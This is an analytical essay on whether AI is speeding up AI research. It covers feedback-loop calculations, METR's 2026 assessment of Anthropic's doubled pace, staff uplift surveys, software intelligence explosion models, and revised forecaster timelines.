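2. A more capable model adds to research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. The *response of research effort* is the percentage it adds for each 1% of capability.
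3. More effort produces more improvements. The *return to research* is the percentage by which efficiency can grow, at an unchanged pace, for each 1% of growth in effort.

Acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research × response of research effort × response of capability > 1*

The product is the strength of the feedback loop. At 1, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 1% gain in the same amount of time, so growth is exponential. Below 1, progress gradually slows, and above 1, it keeps getting faster.

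The return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. For efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate, the amount added each year has to rise by 1% each time efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose earlier discoveries contribute *b* percentage points of that rise (*b* is negative if they make the next ones much harder to find), and each 1% of extra effort contributes *a* percentage points. Effort then has to grow by (1 − *b*) ÷ *a* percent, and the return is the inverse, *a* ÷ (1 − *b*).

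In the earlier example of a company that never buys another chip, each doubling took 80% more work and raised output by 50%, so the loop's strength was log 1.5 ÷ log 1.8, or 0.69. When each doubling raised output by 120% instead, the loop's strength was 1.34.

### What the available numbers give

The return to research can be estimated from past growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year while the number of researchers and the compute for experiments also roughly tripled, which implies a return of about 1.

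The effect of better algorithms on capability is estimated from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against training compute, which is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, or about 4.5 points per doubling. This assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does. The evidence on methods that help only at scale casts doubt on that assumption.

Nobody has directly measured the response of research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% (a logarithmic percentage, nearer 17% when compounded point by point). At that rate, research effort doubles every 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to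 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If research effort quadrupled over those 16 points, it doubled every 8 points, or rose about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.56.

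Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, while research effort depends on experiment compute too. If the two count equally, four times the labour gives twice the research effort, and the strength falls to 0.28.

But this estimate of the return to research could be too low. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all software improvements are included. If effort still only triples, the return is 2.1, and a fourfold rise in effort gives a strength of 1.18, which is above the threshold. Their conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right and on how much one trusts the engineers.

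### The same calculation for newer models

A calculation for the latest models is only illustrative, because the available scores and self-reports don't match up well. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally claim a twelvefold uplift from internal models. The table uses Claude Fable 5.2's published score of 174 in place of those models' scores. It also uses an assumed score of 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, halfway between the two models that set Epoch AI's scale, because it came out between them. That assumption puts Opus 4.8 at 156.

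| Interval | Rise in uplift | ECI points | Points per doubling | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 | 1 to 4 | 16 | 8.0 | 0.56 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2 | 4 to 12 | 18 | 11.4 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 | 1 to 12 | 34 | 9.5 | 0.48 |
| Latest interval, if it began at 162 | 4 to 12 | 12 | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| Latest interval, if the older figure was really 2 | 2 to 12 | 18 | 7.0 | 0.65 |
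| Latest interval, if the newer figure is really 6 | 4 to 6 | 18 | 30.8 | 0.15 |

With a return of 1, no row comes close to the threshold. To reach it over the latest interval, uplift would have had to rise from fourfold to 64-fold.

The table can't show whether the loop is getting stronger, though. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, but the calibration pairs it with Opus 4.8's score. With that score, 156, the loop's strength falls from 0.56 in the earlier interval to 0.40 in the latest one, but if the right score is 162, it rises from 0.41 to 0.60. Cunningham and colleagues believe it is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

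Exaggeration also affects the two intervals differently. If staff always report twice their true uplift, the latest interval's result doesn't change, because a rise from 2 to 6 is still threefold. The earlier interval starts from no uplift, so its strength falls by half.

### A weak loop can still double the pace

A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress as long as chips and staff keep growing. For example, a company might triple its research inputs and its training compute every year. With a return of 1 and no help from AI, its algorithmic efficiency would also triple, so its effective compute would grow ninefold a year.

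Adding a loop with a strength of 0.5 speeds up progress until algorithmic efficiency grows 27-fold a year and effective compute grows 81-fold, which is the doubled pace from the first section. These rates are consistent because, at that strength, 81-fold growth in effective compute multiplies research effort by the square root of 81, or 9. The company's own inputs supply another factor of 3, which gives the 27-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

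If the company stopped adding chips and staff, progress would slow again. A company can therefore double its pace and keep it there for years without self-sustaining acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. A loop of roughly this strength would produce that speedup.

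In this example, uplift must grow ninefold every year just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic. A four- to ninefold labour uplift may be enough to double the company's pace at first, but faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Cotra roughly guesses that after several months the company needs about a tenfold uplift to maintain that pace.

### After AI has taken over the research

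The calibration describes companies where people still do much of the work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen once AI did all of it, if no new chips were added. They compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, so they concluded that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research.

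Their comparison probably gives researchers too much credit, because it leaves out the growth in compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted for this and simulated the result. Their return parameter is

*r* = λ × α ÷ β

Here λ is the parallelism exponent, α is labour's share in research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In their model, AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. They estimated that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance of being above 1.

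The median is close to Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1. The two models differ much more on how much better AI adds to research effort. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, whereas the fourfold uplift at Anthropic implies that it raises research effort by only 48%. Full automation could close much of that gap, so weak feedback today is only limited evidence about how strong the feedback would be after automation.

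Davidson and Houlden's simulations start with AI replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. Five AI researchers estimated that this would speed up overall progress by 2-fold to 20-fold. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 14-fold speed-up on average. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2- to 32-fold for the speed-up in software progress, with a median of 8.

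After the jump, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2<sup>λα(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before. They assume that software can improve by only another 6 to 16 factors of ten, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. They call the limit a massive uncertainty.

The table shows the results of their equations with an eightfold jump, a limit of ten factors of ten (about 33 doublings), and λα set to 0.375, which is the earlier parallelism exponent of 0.75 multiplied by an equal share for labour of 0.5. They assume that software efficiency had been doubling every three months.

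| Starting *r* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 days | 51 days | 12 |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 10 days | 22 |
| 3.6 | 11 days | 2 days | all 33, in under three months |

With *r* starting at 1.2, progress accelerates for only about the first six doublings, and then *r* drops below 1. This run produces 22 doublings in the year, compared with 32 at a steady eightfold pace. At the median estimate, then, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback mostly delays the slowdown.

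AI progress could speed up a lot even if it doesn't sustain its own acceleration. With *r* at 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the first year still brings three times the usual number of doublings. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar result from another model, where full automation brings 3.5 years of progress in one year at the same value of *r*.

Across all their runs, Davidson and Houlden found about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten years into one. They assume that labour and compute can substitute for each other moderately easily, so a severe shortage of compute for experiments would lower both figures.

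A real loop also takes time to complete. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the "generation time", the time needed to complete the loop once, rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes three months and squares capability, for example, capability goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date.

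### Where cheaper inference comes in

Cheaper inference affects the condition only by increasing research effort, since a company can run more AI researchers on the same budget. It doesn't make the next improvement easier to find or increase how much a better algorithm raises capability.

Each time better chips cut the price of inference, research effort rises once, much as it does with hiring, but this doesn't create feedback. The loop gets stronger only if more capable models make inference more efficient, as when AI wrote faster code for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a second loop whose strength adds to that of the main one, so it could in principle lift the total above 1 when the main loop falls short. They think this second loop is weak for now, because the agents in METR's speedrun test gained almost nothing from spending more than a few thousand dollars.

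Spending on inference gives another way to estimate how much research effort rises with each extra ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from 2023 data that one point is worth about 15 to 30% more copies of the model. They multiply this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, since a sensible company divides its spending according to what each input adds. If a point is worth 30% more copies, that share would have to exceed half for research effort to rise by 15% per point. If it is worth only 15%, even spending the whole budget this way would not quite be enough.

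Companies publish almost nothing about this share, but it is growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI eventually did all the research labour using half the budget, and experiments took the other half, AI progress would be right at the threshold for sustaining its own acceleration under the most favourable estimate.

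### Growth spurts

The loop can weaken as AI uses up the improvements it is good at finding. In the earlier example, a training run has two equally expensive parts, and AI can improve only one of them. When AI doubles the efficiency of that part, the cost of the whole run falls by a quarter. The next doubling cuts the remaining cost by a sixth, and the one after that by a tenth.

The feedback weakens at the same time, because the part that AI improves falls from a half of the total cost to a third, and then to a fifth. A loop that starts with a strength of 1.2 drops to 0.8 after one doubling and 0.48 after two. The growth spurt then ends, unless AI learns to improve the other part.

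Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making inference faster, and least with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. An early burst of progress could therefore be mistaken for self-sustaining acceleration. Tracking which components are improving could help distinguish the two. If nearly all the gains come from faster code while architectures and training methods improve at their old pace, the acceleration probably won't last.

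### Narrow and broad acceleration

The condition covers only the abilities that help AI research, so it could be met even if the broad capabilities that determine how useful AI is in the rest of the economy improved no faster than before.

Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if each gain in efficiency kept raising them by about as much as the last. A shortage of suitable training data could prevent that. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might solve old problems in mathematics and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progressed slowly. The acceleration could also spread to other fields, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn efficiently from a few examples while in use.

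The calibration can't distinguish narrow skills from broad ones, because the benchmarks behind the ECI favour tasks with checkable answers. AI research uses both kinds of skill. If choosing the right problem is a broad skill, as METR's evaluation-design task suggests, then rapid progress on narrow skills will strengthen the feedback loop only until choosing problems becomes the bottleneck.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks most AI research is on the favourable side of the line. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes him comparing it to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. Patel argues that in both fields a computer can check the answers, and a persistent system that connects ideas from many areas can find much that people missed. The comparison is strongest for experiments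 that finish quickly, because a proof checker takes minutes, while testing a method that only works at scale may require a training run of several months.

### The case for diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, far below the 0.56 from Anthropic's self-reports. Under the more cautious assumptions that the engineers' true uplift was twofold and that labour counts for half of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives 0.14, which is within Naam's range. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable for someone who heavily discounts the self-reports, but it would be too low if algorithmic efficiency really grows tenfold a year.

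In Smith's summary, Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating.

METR's November assessment is the main evidence against that last claim. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on the method, and drops to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR has observed no strong diminishing returns so far. The assessment weakens Naam's case, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It doesn't show that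 the loop's strength has passed 1, since a strength of 0.5 can double the pace.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but doubt that an explosion is coming. Smith reports their finding that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. One would expect such rising costs with a loop below 1, where faster progress depends on growing budgets.

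The budgets may be part of a feedback loop, however, because better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak to do so. The acceleration would be slower than one driven by software alone, since chips and data centres take years to build, and it falls outside the definition used so far, which holds chips fixed.

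Steve Newman made an earlier version of the sceptical argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was new. Newman pointed out that feedback loops are common but rarely lead to runaway growth. Teachers train other teachers, for example, but teaching doesn't keep getting better as a result. A manufacturer that spends $5 million on research to save $300,000 a year also has a feedback loop, but the savings take more than 16 years to cover the cost of the research. These examples don't show how strong the feedback loop is in AI research.

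Newman expected that automating half of research tasks would be like doubling the staff, and automating 90% like multiplying it by ten. With chips still scarce and ideas getting harder to find, he could imagine AI either doubling the pace of progress for several years or only sustaining the existing pace for longer. METR's finding at Anthropic is close to the first scenario.

In the LessWrong discussion of Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a commenter objected that the best quantitative models, especially Davidson's, predict an explosion. After reading Davidson's work, Newman concluded that their views were mostly compatible, though his own was more conservative about self-improvement. *Lossy self-improvement* presents a more recent version of Newman's position. According to the article, AI models will become central to AI development, but repetition and waste will increase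 as companies add agents and compute.

Newman also listed signs that would change his mind, and some have appeared. One was AI moving beyond routine coding to work such as improving training algorithms, which agents now do in METR's speedrun and in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Another was models depending less on text written by people, which reinforcement learning has made possible where a computer can check the answer. The sign he ranked first was progress that no longer needs exponentially growing research budgets, but the leading companies still triple or quadruple their spending on compute every year.

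## Has AI already begun to speed up AI research?

Most figures on how much AI helps AI researchers come from the companies that employ those researchers. The main outside check is an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team mostly used to analyse the data.

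Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How METR measured the pace

The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic gave METR scores for models it had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that because these models had no launch date, METR could place them on the timeline by the day most employees got access. METR saw the scores but did not ask to try the models.

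| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Assuming that the hardest tasks lie far apart in difficulty makes the newest models look far apart too, so recent progress looks faster. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. So the scores alone can't rule out that the pace hardly changed.

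METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its later rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores the misleading ones. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports two more reasons from METR why 1.9 could be too high. Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks, and its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

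### One jump or a steeper line?

Mowshowitz observes that anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. A single jump can at first look like a lasting speed-up. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10. That year's gain is 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual gain, but the next year's gain is back to 15.

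A larger model could plausibly explain a jump in Mythos Preview's scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of those scores, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more compute for it than its usual trend would predict, progress could slow again once compute returned to trend.

The unreleased models are METR's main evidence against this. Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 in the documentation for a recent Haiku model, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. METR thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more likely than a single jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, and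 dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

A jump plus a moderate acceleration seems at least as plausible as a simple doubling. Anthropic would still be speeding up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the benchmark scores, which leave the question open, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

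The hidden evidence does not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. It adds that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic justifies the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

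METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

### The August risk report

Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

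METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

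In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. If a policy takes effect at exactly 2, whether it applies can depend on the company's choice of words.

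### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the pace in October 2026.

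If a company's pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2, with AI supplying 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

#### More chips

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which leaves experiment compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, because otherwise they can't test their extra ideas.

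Tadepalli uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI triples the researchers' output and the company triples their experiment compute, progress triples. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% share gives 44% as AI's share of the acceleration.

This argument rests on Anthropic's incentives rather than on records of what it did. Chips were scarce and customers were paying to use them, so the company may have been unable to expand its experiments that fast. Anthropic would also have had less reason to buy the extra chips if AI hadn't made its researchers more productive, so in one sense AI deserves credit for both shares. But estimating how far AI could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips requires separating them.

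Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons from METR's result that extra labour alone has roughly doubled the pace, and that this rules out the view that a shortage of compute would cancel nearly all the benefit of adding labour. Davidson assumes that compute growth did not speed up. If experiment compute did grow faster, as Tadepalli expects, the doubling is much weaker evidence that labour can replace chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a company that can keep adding chips might not notice one.

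#### New training methods

Some of the faster progress may come from reinforcement learning, which gave researchers a productive new way to improve models. In that case, progress sped up because the work got easier, and AI's help mattered less. Davidson thinks this explains part of the speed-up, but points out that there could still be reason to expect further acceleration even if AI's role was small. If AI added little research effort and progress still doubled, each unit of effort must have achieved more than people expected, which would strengthen a different step in the feedback loop, the one from research effort to progress.

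However, a new method can run out of easy gains. A large one-off benefit from reinforcement learning around the end of 2025 would look much like the Mythos jump.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. The calculation has three steps.

1. *From overall progress to algorithms.* If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.
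2. *From algorithms to labour.* If labour and experiment compute are equally important and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. *Harder problems.* The uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace as the easy improvements run out, which brings Cotra's guess for today to about 10.

This is a gain in speed rather than headcount, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, no matter how many.

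Readers can easily repeat the first two steps with other inputs. The table is based on the assumption that training compute and algorithms each contributed half of normal progress.

| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithms from AI | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace doubled, all because of AI | 3× | 9× |
| Pace doubled, 80% of the increase because of AI | 2.1× | 4.6× |
| Pace rose 1.3-fold, all because of AI | 1.6× | 2.6× |
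| Pace tripled, all because of AI | 5× | 25× |
| Pace doubled, with experiment compute rising as much as labour | 3× | 3× |

The third and fourth rows use the two figures that would not have surprised METR, but they imply uplifts that differ almost tenfold. In the last row, AI and chips together produce the threefold speed-up in algorithms. If Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its researchers' output, it needed a labour uplift of only 3, compared with 9 in the first row.

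Cotra finds the tenfold estimate surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. But the match does little to confirm either number, because the range is so wide that many possible reports would have matched some version of the calculation.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

The twelvefold figure is the average answer from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack in October 2026. Staff voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because staff answered with little deliberation.

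Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure came from a somewhat better survey. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

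Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that number strictly. If the uplift is really fourfold, Anthropic should be indifferent between having AI and having technical staff who, without AI, do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls an uplift of this kind very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that its author, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

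People's impressions of how AI affects their speed can be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still informative. They thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If an estimated twelvefold uplift were too high by the same factor, the true uplift would be eightfold, which is still large. No comparable trial has tested people who run many agents at once, and they might misjudge their speed by more.

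In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. They put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR thought even these estimates might be too high.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and said the survey was too small and its answer choices too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The same faults would weaken surveys that report a large uplift.

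### Eight times as much code

Records of output avoid the problem of self-reports, but they don't necessarily measure productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's total output. If a line of code is worth as much as before, output more than doubles in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and only Claude checked the mathematics.

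The disagreement could come from different assumptions about how much code contributes to a researcher's output and how much of the new code matters. Suppose code and everything else a researcher does combine as in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If code has a weight of one half, eight times the code gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8, times the output. If its weight is one third, the result is 2 times. If half the new code is padding, or useful but unimportant, the increase in code is effectively fourfold, and those results fall to 2 and 1.6 times.

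Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That counts as a large gain in output, but it did not bring the company's next model forward by anything like four years, because the company would never have assigned anyone to the job.

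Anthropic reports that review has become a bottleneck there too, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change, and Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

OpenAI's published figures have the same limitation. The company reports that its agents run for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and that the share of research compute they use has grown a hundredfold. Both figures measure how much the company uses agents, not how much sooner its next model will arrive.

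### Which parts of research has AI taken over?

To test one research skill, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a saving on real training runs.

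In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

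Anthropic also tried to measure judgement during real research sessions. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step or the human's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

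Anthropic chose moments when the humans had erred, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the human's move was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence than either score alone, since both models faced the same moments. A model that catches its user's mistakes could save a lot of time even if it couldn't lead the work.

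Claude's success rate on ordinary work has also risen. In May 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude again judged success, and Anthropic cautions that the rate can shift with changes in what people ask for.

All of this fits METR's finding that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life".

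### Which of the four beginnings has happened?

AI contributes measurably to AI research. Even if METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration is right, Claude still writes most of Anthropic's code and runs experiments that people used to skip.

Whether Anthropic has reached a *doubled pace* depends on the baseline. The company's policy uses its fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, while METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period includes an unusually slow stretch, the policy's baseline would be higher and the ratio lower than 1.9. But AI was already helping with some of the work in 2025, and excluding that help would lower the baseline and raise the ratio. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but the public evidence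 fits a 1.5-fold speed-up nearly as well.

The finding also covers only one company. No outside group has published a similar assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the estimate that includes all developers is only 1.4. If Anthropic was catching up with its rivals during 2026, its pace would overstate how fast the field is moving.

*Research automatability* has not arrived, since people still choose the problems and AI can't yet do the most important training work without them. But Davidson takes METR's result as strong evidence that full automation is closer than it had seemed, and other forecasters have moved their dates earlier for similar reasons.

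METR's data can't establish *self-sustaining acceleration*, because Anthropic kept adding chips and staff throughout the period. To test for it directly, a company would have to stop adding both and see whether its progress still sped up, but no company in a race has any reason to do that. Davidson thinks METR's result makes continued acceleration after full automation more likely, but that it "could go either way".

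## What dates do forecasters now give, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates within two weeks. The biggest change came from the AI Futures Project. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, all the authors thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their model had treated the speed-up implied by METR's figures as very unlikely, and its design helps explain both the miss and the new dates.

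### How the AI Futures Project's model produces a date

The project replaced the forecasting model behind its *AI 2027* scenario in December 2025, and has revised the new one several times since. It simulates a leading AI company as a loop:

1. Effective compute determines how capable the company's models are.
2. More capable models can do a larger share of the coding. The simulation adds their work to that of the human engineers.
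3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
5. The results raise algorithmic efficiency, though each gain is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and extra training compute then raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

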